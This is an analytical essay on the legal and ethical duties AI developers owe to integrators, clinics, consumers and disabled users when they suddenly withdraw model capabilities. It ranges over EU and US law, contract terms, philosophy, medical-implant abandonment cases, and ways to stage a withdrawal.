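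Google's 90 days' notice would probably have satisfied the regulation, but Cerberus would still have lost its text commands, because the regulation governs how platforms make changes and lets them decide whether to make them. Platforms can also skip the notice period for new terms when the law requires an immediate change, or when they face an unforeseen and imminent danger such as fraud or a cybersecurity risk.

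The regulation almost certainly doesn't cover model APIs. It applies only to services that let businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between them. A model developer sells answers to the integrator but doesn't introduce the integrator to customers. The preamble also excludes services sold purely between businesses and interfaces that only connect hardware and applications. The six-person firm would be excluded anyway because it sells its intake tool to clinics, not consumers. The regulation might still cover a store inside a chat product where outside companies offer their own apps to the public.

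Even this protection may disappear. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the regulation for repeal under the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package meant to simplify EU digital law. The repeal was still in the title of a June 2026 negotiating draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament come next, so the regulation remains in force for now.

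Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that legislators would have to amend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, before they could repeal the 2019 regulation, because the act borrows definitions from it. Göhsl thinks they should amend the act anyway to bring it up to date with AI. They could then also decide whether companies that depend on a model deserve the same notice as companies that depend on an app store.

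### What the contract gives an integrator

Without a statute, an integrator has to rely on its contract, which the developer usually writes. The terms that applied in 2025 left the three largest Western developers a great deal of room:

- Anthropic could end a commercial contract without cause on 30 days' notice. It could also suspend all or part of the service to deal with a security risk, a breach of its rules or a legal prohibition, and promised only reasonable efforts to give notice.
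- OpenAI promised business customers 30 days' notice of changes to the contract that materially affected their rights. This applied to the legal text, and a model can lose an ability without any change to the text.
- Google's general API terms let it discontinue an API, or any feature of one, at any time and for any reason without liability.

Contracts with resellers can promise more notice. Amazon's customer agreement promised 12 months' notice before AWS discontinued a material function of a service or changed an API so that existing programs stopped working. It made exceptions for security, legal requirements and cases where notice would be too burdensome. However, the promise may not cover a model that begins to refuse questions about doses, because Amazon's service still delivers the requests and the refusals.

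Developers also limit what a customer can recover. Anthropic and OpenAI capped their liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and Google's general API terms capped it at six months' fees. All three excluded lost profits. Suppose the six-person firm pays $2,000 a month for its model and loses clinics worth $150,000 a year when the medicine warnings stop. It could recover at most $24,000 from Anthropic or OpenAI, or $12,000 from Google, and the terms would exclude the $150,000 as lost profit.

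The firm would also have to prove a breach before the cap mattered. Developers promise access to a service and rarely promise that a model will keep answering a particular kind of question, so the firm would most likely recover nothing. It might do better if the developer had broken a specific promise, such as by shutting a model down before an announced date. Courts in some countries, including Germany, can strike out one-sided standard terms even between businesses, but a clause choosing another country's law may prevent the firm from using this protection. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but outsiders seldom see them.

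### What consumers can claim

EU consumers have clearer rights than integrators. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, which member states have applied since January 2022, covers changes to digital services that a company supplies over time. Unless a change is needed to keep the service up to standard, the company may make it only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and the consumer pays nothing extra. The company must explain the change clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

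An adult Replika subscriber in Spain would probably have had a good claim in February 2023, because Luka removed a paid feature without notice. A subscriber who had paid €60 for a year and left after one month would have got back €55 for the unused 11 months. Whether the subscriber could also claim damages depends on national law. The directive doesn't require the company to restore the feature.

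The directive also gives companies a reason to let consumers keep the unmodified service, the remedy that reduced mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. If consumers can keep it at no extra cost, and it still works properly, the right to cancel doesn't apply. Luka eventually offered roughly this remedy to its earlier users. The directive covers many free services whose users supply personal data instead of money, but a right to cancel does little for someone who pays nothing and wants the companion back.

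An integrator that sells to consumers has these duties even when an upstream supplier made the change. If the integrator learns that its model has lost a capability only after the fact, it can't give its customers advance notice. Article 20 of the directive lets the integrator seek redress from the supplier responsible, under conditions that national law sets, but a liability cap in the supplier's contract may leave little to recover.

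The United States has no general equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2016 it looked into the smart-home company Nest, which had shut down the online service behind its Revolv hub and left the devices useless. FTC staff thought this could cause substantial harm that buyers couldn't reasonably have avoided, but they closed the matter without action, partly because Nest was offering full refunds. A company is easier to fault for disabling a device people bought outright than for changing a monthly subscription whose terms allow changes.

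### Patients and disabled people

Article 10a of the EU's medical device regulation, in force since January 2025, requires manufacturers to give warning before they stop or interrupt the supply of a device if they can foresee that doing so risks serious harm to patients or public health. Except in exceptional circumstances, they must tell the national authority, and the hospitals, clinicians and companies they supply directly, at least six months ahead. Distributors must then warn their own customers without undue delay. These warnings start with the device's manufacturer. They would solve much of the clinic's problem if they started with the model's developer, but a general-purpose model isn't a medical device unless its developer intends it for a medical purpose.

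US law is narrower. Under section 506J of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, makers of certain critical devices must warn the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of interruptions during or ahead of a public health emergency.

Accessibility law mainly concerns whether disabled people can use a company's own product or service. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to a list of products and services that includes smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shopping. An app that describes the user's photographs isn't on the list, and service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt. So if Be My Eyes lost face descriptions again, its users would struggle to get them back under the act, although the app's buttons and menus might have to meet the act's standards if the app sells something.

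The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public, including doctors' offices, to communicate effectively with disabled people. Federal courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to use accessible technology, but a private customer can't use it to make a developer keep a feature. Most of the duty therefore falls on the business that serves the disabled person. If a clinic's tablet stops reading forms aloud to blind patients, the clinic must still find another way, such as asking a nurse to read them.

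### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Article 93 allows talks with the provider beforehand, but doesn't require anyone to warn integrators or give them time to adapt.

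Article 53 does require providers to give integrators documentation and keep it up to date, covering matters such as acceptable uses and the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs. A developer that shortened its model's context window would have to update this documentation, but the act sets no notice period. A new classifier that blocks questions about doses might not change any of the listed items.

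Article 20 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules and withdraws or disables it must inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. This duty doesn't apply yet, because the high-risk rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Governments and Parliament agreed the new timetable in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the amended law took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

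Notice is hardest to get when a government itself demands the withdrawal, as the US government did in June 2026.

### A clinic that loses its warnings overnight

Suppose that on a Sunday night the developer blocks questions about dangerous doses, and on Monday the intake tool produces summaries without warnings. One clinic that uses the tool is in Lyon and another is in Ohio.

The Lyon tool is probably a medical device. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The six-person firm would then be the manufacturer, with a duty to investigate the fault, correct it and warn the clinics. Article 10a would help less, because the firm can't give six months' notice of something it didn't anticipate. It is also unclear whether the loss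 of one function counts as an interruption of supply if the tool still runs.

In Ohio, the intake tool may not legally be a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded from that category some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the tool qualifies for this exclusion, the FDA's rules on reporting and correcting faulty devices don't apply, and the clinic depends on its contract with the firm for notice and recourse.

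| Who has a claim | Lyon | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, against the developer or reseller | Contract only, and probably no breach | The same |
| The clinic, against the firm | Contract, plus the firm's duties as a device manufacturer | Contract |
| An injured patient | A claim against the clinic, and possibly against the firm and the developer for a defective product | A malpractice claim, with product liability depending on state law |

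The Lyon patient's position may improve soon. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and companies can't exclude this liability by contract. A patient who suffered an overdose could therefore argue that the developer's change made the tool defective. The developer would reply that refusing a question is a safety measure, and that the firm should have designed its software to notice a refusal. No court has settled this yet because the directive is so new.

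Neither legal system requires the developer to tell the clinic, which it may not know exists. The firm can't pass on a warning it never received, and the reseller may regard the change as the developer's responsibility. None of these rules specifically requires a developer to make a blocked answer easy for software to recognise, which would have exposed the fault on Monday morning. The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't compensate the firm for its lost customers. If the doctors notice the missing warnings and prevent harm to patients by spending a week checking every prescription by hand, the clinic can recover the cost of that week only if its contract with the firm allows it.

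## When is abrupt withdrawal wrong?

A developer that blocks questions about dangerous doses overnight may have wronged the clinic even if it broke no law or contract. One reason is that the developer encouraged people to rely on the model. Another is that their safety depends on the developer's decisions, whatever it told them. The developer may also have a duty like that of a doctor or lawyer, who can stop working for someone but not without warning.

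### Encouraging people to rely on a service

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon treats a broken promise as one case of the wider wrong of leading people to expect something and then letting them down. In his account, people must take care not to create false expectations that could cause others serious loss. If they have created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. They must do what was expected only if they intentionally assured someone who wanted the assurance, and both sides understood this. Even then, they may have a special justification for not doing it.

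Developers seldom give that kind of assurance about a single capability, so the duty to prevent losses fits them best. A developer that markets its model to hospitals gives them reason to expect the model to keep answering medical questions. The developer could fulfill this duty without keeping the capability forever, by warning hospitals early enough for them to make other arrangements or by paying for what they lose.

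Scanlon's critics say his account of promises is circular, because a promise gives people a reason to expect something only if they already think the promise binds its maker. *Scanlon on Promising* argues that every theory of this kind runs into a logical impasse. The dispute matters less here, since carelessly leading people to expect something can cause them losses even if nobody promised anything.

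Courts in common-law countries apply a related idea, promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it. In 1958 the Supreme Court of California applied it to a contractor who had used a paving company's price in his bid to build a school. After he won the work, the company said it had made a mistake and would not pave at that price. He had to pay another firm $3,817 more, and the court made the first company cover the difference. By the same measure, the six-person software firm could claim the cost of moving its medicine checks to another model. But the contractor had relied on a definite price, and no developer had told the firm that its model would always list dangerous doses.

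Developers can also point out that their terms allowed them to end access. This is a good answer to the software firm, which accepted the terms and could have arranged a fallback, but a weaker one to the clinic and its patients, who accepted nothing. Knowing that a capability may end one day also doesn't help a doctor who needs to know that it ended last night. If the developer's sales staff describe the model as dependable for clinical work, customers can reasonably believe them over the small print. So the terms are a strong defence against a claim to keep the capability, but a much weaker one against a claim to be told that it has gone.

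### Depending on someone else's decisions

Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that special duties don't depend on promises or contracts. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog's summary of the book, the more someone's interests depend on a person's choices, the stronger that person's special duties to them. The main rival view, which the same blog describes in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, is that people acquire special duties only by taking them on voluntarily. That view has trouble explaining family duties, since nobody chooses their parents, yet most people think they owe their parents something when they grow frail. According to *Professional Responsibilities*, Goodin also traces the duties of doctors and lawyers to their clients' vulnerability.

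On this view, a developer's duties vary with what people lose and how easily they can replace it. A programmer who already pays for models from two developers may lose an afternoon. When Be My Eyes stopped describing pictures with faces in them, its blind users lost something they could replace only by asking a sighted person. The developer's small print doesn't change either loss, and neither does the number of companies between the user and the developer.

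The principle may seem to penalise whoever helps. Suppose two companies could each build an app that describes photographs to blind people. One builds it, runs it free for five years and then stops, while the other never tries. If only the first company has duties to blind people, a cautious company will avoid helping. Anders Sandberg raises a similar worry about medicine in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog. He thinks that making companies responsible for after-care could create many liabilities in the implant market and slow the development of new devices.

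Goodin could reply that blind people are also vulnerable to the company that never tried, if it could easily have helped them. That removes the unfairness, but it applies the duty to so many companies that it no longer explains what is special about withdrawing help from people who already depend on it. A better reply is that the first company changed blind people's situation. Some of them stopped asking neighbours for help or gave up another app, and the company may have gained customers, data or a good reputation in return.

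The objection is also much weaker against a duty to give notice than against a duty to continue. Few companies would decide against offering an app because they had to send an email before closing it, but almost all would if they had to run it forever.

### What doctors and lawyers owe when they leave

The American Medical Association (AMA) lets doctors withdraw from a case, but they must give the patient enough notice to find another doctor and help transfer care where appropriate. The AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) also asks doctors to warn patients at the start about anything foreseeable that might interrupt their care.

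Lawyers have similar duties. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.16 requires a lawyer who stops representing a client to take reasonably practicable steps to protect them, such as giving notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding unearned fees. The rule also lets a lawyer withdraw if doing so won't have a "material adverse effect" on the client's interests. California left out this ground, but bars lawyers from withdrawing on any ground without taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to the client's rights (Moses, 2025, *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship*). By contrast, a client can dismiss a lawyer at any time, with or without cause, according to National Law Review.

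A model developer resembles these professionals in some ways. It knows far more than its customers about what the model can do, and they may be unable to replace the model quickly. But the AMA's *Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) requires doctors to put the patient's welfare above their own interests and their obligations to others. A developer can't do that for each customer, because it makes one decision for millions of people whose interests conflict. It would also be reckless to ignore everyone else's safety to please one customer.

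Some companies that build products on these models come closer to having professional duties. Users of a therapy app such as Ash could reasonably expect its maker to behave somewhat like a therapist. The doctor at the clinic must still catch dangerous combinations of medicines if the intake tool stops warning about them. If nobody tells the doctor about the change, the developer's silence makes that duty harder to meet. That is a reason for the developer to give notice even if it has no professional duties of its own.

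The lawyer's duties to hand over papers and refund fees also apply easily to developers. A developer can let people export their conversations and refund the part of a subscription they can no longer use, without knowing anything about them as individuals. Giving them time to find a replacement is harder, because the developer can't see whether a tenant is halfway through answering an eviction notice when the model stops helping.

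### Implants whose maker stopped supporting them

Some of the clearest cases of abandonment involve people who had the product implanted. More than 350 people received the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight Medical Products for people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera mounted on glasses sent video to a small processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels and passed that to the implant. Terry Byland, who had implants in both eyes, told Science Friday in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that the device helped him stay inside the lines of a pedestrian crossing.

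In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to its users that it would stop making the Argus II but that the level of support would not change. On 31 March 2020 it laid off 84 of its 108 employees, according to *Second Sight to wind down on Covid-19 impact* (2020). It didn't tell the users. One user, Ross Doerr, was expecting a software upgrade and found out when he rang his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Later, when his doctor wanted to check for a possible brain tumour, Doerr couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant. He said he had learned that lifetime support lasts only as long as the company that promises it. Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* describes another user whose processing unit shattered that November and who had to find a refurbished replacement through an appeal for help.

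Second Sight had led users to expect continued support by promising it in its letter and by offering them "the capacity for future hardware and software upgrades" on its website. No other company could repair the implant, so users depended almost entirely on Second Sight.

Second Sight's best defence is that it had run out of money. Sandberg argues that a bankrupt company can't have a duty to provide support it can't pay for, because "ought" implies "can". Second Sight avoided bankruptcy, but its acting chief executive told the Foundation Fighting Blindness (2022) that going from more than 120 staff to 12 had made it difficult to provide the earlier level of support. Byland, who had worked with the company since 2005, thought its staff had done their best until the funding dried up.

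The company's lack of money is a better excuse for the missing upgrades than for not informing its users. Writing to about 350 people is cheap, and the company did write to them about its remaining spare parts after journalists began asking questions. A developer that partially withdraws a model rarely has the excuse of lacking money, because it is still running the model for other customers. But its users are usually better placed, since they don't need surgery to change models and many can find another one the same day.

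### Planned endings in clinical trials

Second Sight's customers could at least hope that the company would last, whereas people in an implant trial know that the trial will end. The researchers can therefore plan for what happens next, and ethicists have argued for years about what researchers owe the participants.

*The ethics of explantation* (Hansson, 2021) describes the Dobelle project, in which blind people had electrodes placed on the surface of the brain between about 1975 and 2005. Some learned to use the resulting patterns of light to detect objects or find their way. They felt a profound loss when the device failed or the study ended, and some had paid up to $200,000 to take part. In a later trial of brain stimulation for severe depression, participants who had improved could keep the treatment only if they paid for it themselves or found a donor. The 2025 review *Ethical, legal,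 and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* reports that some trial participants were willing to take out second mortgages to keep a device.

The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins therefore proposed a principle of non-abandonment, under which researchers who implant a device, and their sponsors, must provide and pay for ongoing care. A group of clinicians and ethicists objected that researchers shouldn't have to pay even for removing a device if the cost would make the research unsustainable. Hansson replied that a trial shouldn't take place without enough money to respect its participants' rights. His reply is convincing for a planned trial, because the researchers know the likely costs before they operate on anyone.

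Some implant developers think careful consent affects whether ending access is wrong. One respondent in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the end of access a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit, and participants still agree. This is more honest than a warning in the small print of an AI developer's terms. But accepting that a device may not work is different from accepting that it may work and then stop. Participants also agree before they know what the benefit is like. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* (van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues, 2026) recommends revisiting consent during the study, because people's wishes can change and many forget what they were told about how it ends.

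Their guidance also shows how little the field has settled. They use "must" for legal requirements, "should" for established ethical guidelines and "it is recommended" for ideas from the academic literature. They say participants "must" have a choice about removing the device, but they only recommend that researchers offer continued access to those who benefit. An October 2026 review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that the research on abandonment supports planning ahead but doesn't establish a universal legal rule.

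Public opinion seems to favour sharing the burden. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from a nationally representative survey in which 77% of respondents rejected making participants solely responsible for maintaining a device that helps them. That doesn't show who they think should pay.

If researchers who implant devices in people's brains have no agreed duty to keep them running forever, it is hard to argue that a software developer must keep a capability available forever. Hansson's point about planning applies more directly. A developer that markets a capability for safety-critical work should decide how it would end the service before it sells the first licence.

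*Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* summarises a more specific definition of abandonment from the neurologist Michael Okun and colleagues. It includes failing to get proper consent, failing to provide reasonable support before the end of a device's labelled lifetime, and failing to deal with immediate safety needs. Model developers publish retirement dates for whole models but rarely give individual abilities anything like a labelled lifetime. A customer who checks a model's retirement date may therefore think that all its abilities will last until then.

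### Is taking something away worse than never giving it?

Many medical ethicists hold that stopping a treatment is no worse in itself than not starting it. If it were worse, doctors might hesitate to try treatments that could fail. Yet doctors are freer to decline a new patient than to drop an existing one. According to *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001), the AMA's code at that time let physicians choose whom they served but forbade them to neglect a patient once they had taken on the case. These positions are compatible because a doctor can stop a treatment that no longer helps and still look after the patient.

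Whether abrupt withdrawal is wrong depends a lot on whether people end up worse off than if they had never had the capability. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients arrive with a dangerous combination of medicines. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Dangerous combinations the clinic catches |
|---|---|
| It never had the intake tool | 90 |
| The tool gives warnings | 98 |
| The developer has withdrawn the warnings, and the doctor knows | 90 |
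| The developer has withdrawn the warnings, and the doctor doesn't know | 70 |

The last figure is the lowest on the assumption, which the mammography experiment supports, that a doctor who expects warnings checks less carefully.

If the doctor knows about the withdrawal, the clinic loses the eight extra catches and is back where it would have been without the tool. Someone who thinks the developer was free never to offer the tool has little reason to call this wrong. If the doctor doesn't know, the clinic misses 20 more combinations than if the tool had never existed. Leaving patients worse off in this way is hard to defend, even if withdrawing a benefit is morally no different from withholding it.

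People who are warned may still end up worse off than before they had the tool. The clinic may have dismissed the pharmacist who used to check prescriptions, or the doctor may be out of practice. If the clinic then catches only 85 combinations, the five additional misses result from having relied on the tool, and the developer can reduce that number by giving the clinic time to hire someone or practise.

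The grief of losing something also counts. The people in the Dobelle project might never have felt that grief without their implants. But the implants also gave them a period of limited sight, so their grief doesn't prove that they would have been better off never receiving them. A comparison of what people can do before and after a service leaves out this grief.

### People who never agreed to the service

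A capability can also endanger people who have never used it. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims never agreed to any terms and can't protect themselves by switching to another supplier. Under Goodin's principle, they may have a stronger claim on the developer than any customer. A doctor's loyalty to the patient offers little guidance here, because customers' convenience can't outweigh a serious risk to strangers' lives.

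The danger weakens the case for advance notice, since every extra day leaves the capability available to people who would misuse it. Suppose the developer estimates a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone will use the model to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people. Each day of delay would then cause one death on average, and 30 days' notice would cause 30. Announcing the date could increase the risk, because anyone who planned to misuse the model would hurry. Notice would be justified only if each extra day saved at least one life among the people who depend on the capability. In this example, an immediate cut is almost certainly right.

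Most cases are less clear. The weakness that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June exposed only routine defensive work, according to Anthropic. If that was correct, a few days' notice would have done almost no harm. The developer also usually estimates the danger itself, and one that wanted to remove a capability to save money could describe it as dangerous. Customers can't check the claim without evidence, so a company that skips the notice period for safety reasons owes them an explanation as soon as it can give one without helping attackers.

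Even a real emergency seldom justifies failing to tell users once a capability has been withdrawn. Telling a clinic at the moment its dose warnings stop gives a poisoner no extra time to misuse the model, and it lets the doctor start checking doses by hand. Anthropic worried that visible blocks help people probe a filter, but a developer can name the blocked subject without explaining how the filter recognises it.

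The danger doesn't remove every duty to help people afterwards. The D.C. Bar's version of Rule 1.16 requires lawyers to take steps to protect the client in connection with "any termination", which would include one the law forces on them. Maine's commentary on the rule, in *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.16*, goes further by requiring even a lawyer whom the client has dismissed unfairly to take all reasonable steps to limit the harm to the client. Anthropic was in a roughly similar position in June, when the government ended the service against the company's wishes. It couldn't keep Fable 5 running, but it could still refund customers and help them move to another model.

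The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an example of the same idea. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker was right to do it but still owes the owner for the furniture. A developer that cuts off a dangerous capability may likewise act rightly and still owe something to the harmless customers who are harmed by the loss, because they did nothing wrong and the public benefits at their expense.

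The main difficulty with this argument is its effect on safety. O'Brien and colleagues warned that dependence already makes developers slower to restrict a model, and a large compensation bill could make them slower still. A company that expects to pay millions may persuade itself that the danger is small. Modest duties, such as refunds for unused service and help moving to an alternative, avoid most of this problem because they cost little compared with the liability the developer might face if someone misused the capability.

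When helping customers, the developer shouldn't direct them to a rival model that still answers the dangerous questions, because that would defeat the purpose of the cut. It could instead direct the clinic to an ordinary database of drug interactions. It should also restore harmless uses when it can separate them from the dangerous ones. The danger justified blocking nearly all biology questions in Fable 5 only as long as Anthropic had no narrower filter that worked.

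### Where the arguments agree

An abrupt withdrawal is wrong under all of these arguments when the developer knew, or should have known, that people relied on the capability for something important, those people had no quick replacement, and a warning would not have endangered anyone else. Second Sight's silence in 2020 met all three conditions. Luka's removal of romantic features from Replika nearly met them for adults outside Italy, since the company had built the attachment into its product and gave them no warning. Both companies could have avoided much of the wrong without offering the service indefinitely.

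Under these arguments, a developer may withdraw a capability immediately if a serious danger makes waiting unsafe, but it still has good reason to tell people at once and help those who pose no danger to adjust. Under the same arguments, a developer does little wrong when it gives good notice before removing a minor feature that customers can easily replace.

The three arguments lead to different conclusions about the clinic. The developer never assured the clinic of anything and may not know it exists, so Scanlon's duties are weak unless the developer marketed the model for clinical work. For Goodin, the patients' dependence is enough to create a duty. The comparison with doctors puts most of the responsibility on the clinic's own doctor, who can act only after learning that the warnings have stopped. Anyone who accepts any of the three arguments therefore has a reason to want a blocked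 answer to look different from an empty list, whether or not they think the developer owes the clinic anything more.

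## How can a withdrawal be carried out with the least harm?

A developer can mark blocked answers in a way that software recognises, but only if it designed the mark before it needed to block anything. Most other ways of limiting the harm also take preparation. For example, a developer needs to identify its safety-critical customers, such as clinics, before an emergency, because it may not have time to find them during one.

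O'Brien and colleagues divide the process into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides which dangers would justify a restriction, what evidence would trigger one and who may order it. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose users an interruption could harm. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these fallbacks and to state plainly that the developer may restrict the model.

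During monitoring, the developer looks for the evidence it listed, using tests, usage logs and reports from outsiders. Staff classify each alarm as a real incident, a harmless activity they already know about, or a false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown, which reduces the damage from false alarms.

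Execution starts when the team confirms a serious incident. The team alerts the authorities and contacts safety-critical customers at once so that they can switch to their fallbacks. It also contains the problem, perhaps by closing a single account, and then works on the cause, which can mean retraining the model. During recovery, the developer decides whether the model is safe to restore, offers refunds or credits, and works out why it missed the danger during its preparations.

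One of their invented cases shows why the plan has to name who decides. A model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five, the security team knows something is badly wrong, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without asking them, because the written plan allows it.

### How narrow should the cut be?

A narrower withdrawal leaves fewer people needing a fallback or an exemption. A developer can restrict a whole subject or a specific task. Fable 5's first biology filter covered nearly all of biology. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux objected that if every new model had the same limits, people couldn't ask about their own health or undergraduate coursework.

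Anthropic's later cybersecurity filter depended more on the task. It let Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, but still sent the Opus models any requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for weaknesses. The same approach would let the clinic's model list risky combinations among a patient's own prescriptions while refusing to work out a lethal dose. But a poisoner could disguise a request for a lethal dose as a prescription check, so filtering by task needs a better classifier than blocking the whole subject.

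### How fast should it take effect?

The speed of a withdrawal should depend on the danger, but developers have no agreed way to measure danger. In June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Its proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

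The weakness that led to the June suspension would have scored near the bottom on the first measure, because weaker models could do what it allowed. Anthropic also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. But the proposed scale scores the danger of leaving a capability on, not the harm of removing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could help add a score for that harm, since all three resell Claude to integrators.

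A developer needs to estimate two things to choose a notice period: how much harm notice would prevent, and how much harm the capability would cause in the meantime. Suppose that 30 days' notice would prevent 50 units of harm to the people who depend on the capability, and that leaving it on causes *d* units of harm a day. An immediate cut is then better only if 30*d* is more than 50, which means *d* is more than about 1.7 units a day.

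The 50 units should include only harm that the notice would prevent. Kim found that most integrators moved after the shutdown date, so many of them would probably waste part of the 30 days. If the notice prevented only 20 units, an immediate cut would be better when leaving the capability available causes more than about 0.7 units of harm a day.

### Treating users differently

A developer can withdraw a capability from new users first and from existing users later. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its face-analysis features from new customers immediately but gave existing ones about a year. New users lose nothing they rely on, and turning them away keeps the number of people who depend on the capability from growing during the notice period. It also hinders attackers who open new accounts, such as companies that copy models through thousands of fake accounts, but it doesn't affect attackers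 who already have an account.

A stricter mixed plan also cuts off most existing users immediately and keeps the capability on for 30 days only for customers on an allowlist. Suppose these customers account for 40 of the 50 units of harm, because their uses are the most sensitive, but only a tenth of the daily danger, because the developer has checked who they are. The plan then causes 10 units of harm to the customers it cuts off, plus 3*d* from leaving the capability on for the others.

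| Daily harm from leaving the capability on | 30 days' notice for everyone | Mixed plan | Immediate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 10.6 | 50 |
| 1.7 | 51 | 15.1 | 50 |
| 5 | 150 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 600 | 70 | 50 |

With these invented numbers, full notice does the least harm if *d* is below about 0.4, an immediate cut does the least if *d* is above about 13, and the mixed plan does the least in between. Developers will rarely know *d* precisely, but one that knows only that it lies between 1 and 10 would still choose the mixed plan.

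The result depends on the allowlisted accounts being much safer than the rest. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, attackers have a tool that might let them break into those accounts, so the company shuts everyone out. If the allowlisted accounts carried half the danger instead of a tenth, the mixed plan would beat an immediate cut only when *d* was below about 2.7.

An exemption can also keep important customers on a faulty model. In the case of the hijacked requests, an automatic limit first cut off everyone except a few essential users, who kept getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. Customers in that position should be able to choose their fallback instead. The clinic would benefit from the exemption list only if the software firm was on it, and the firm would have to apply before the emergency.

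### Verified access as a middle way

Some developers keep a permanent allowlist of verified professionals who need a restricted capability, and leave the filter on for everyone else. By 2025, Anthropic was letting some users work with models whose answers its classifiers did not restrict.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now does this for biology. The company says it gives life science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Participants can use a Mythos model for professional research and drug development, work that Fable hands over to a weaker model. The other filters stay on, so a verified virologist still can't use the model to write software exploits.

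The programme came after the filter, and Anthropic announced the first participants on 1 September, 12 weeks after it launched Fable 5. Only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, and IntuitionLabs, an AI firm that serves the drug industry, described the programme as invite-only. By November, researchers could apply to use the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For safety monitoring, Anthropic by default stores users' inputs to these models for 30 days. It described an interim exception only for some customers of its separate cybersecurity programme, so the storage could be a problem for a hospital laboratory that can't let patient data leave its own systems.

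OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses. Those that OpenAI approves can use the company's mainline models for legitimate biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance and biosafety and security controls. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

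OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its strongest biology model, to vetted business customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in June. Organisations without an Enterprise account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription isn't enough, API access needs separate approval, and academic labs at US universities apply through their own plan.

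These rules leave out several groups of people with legitimate needs:

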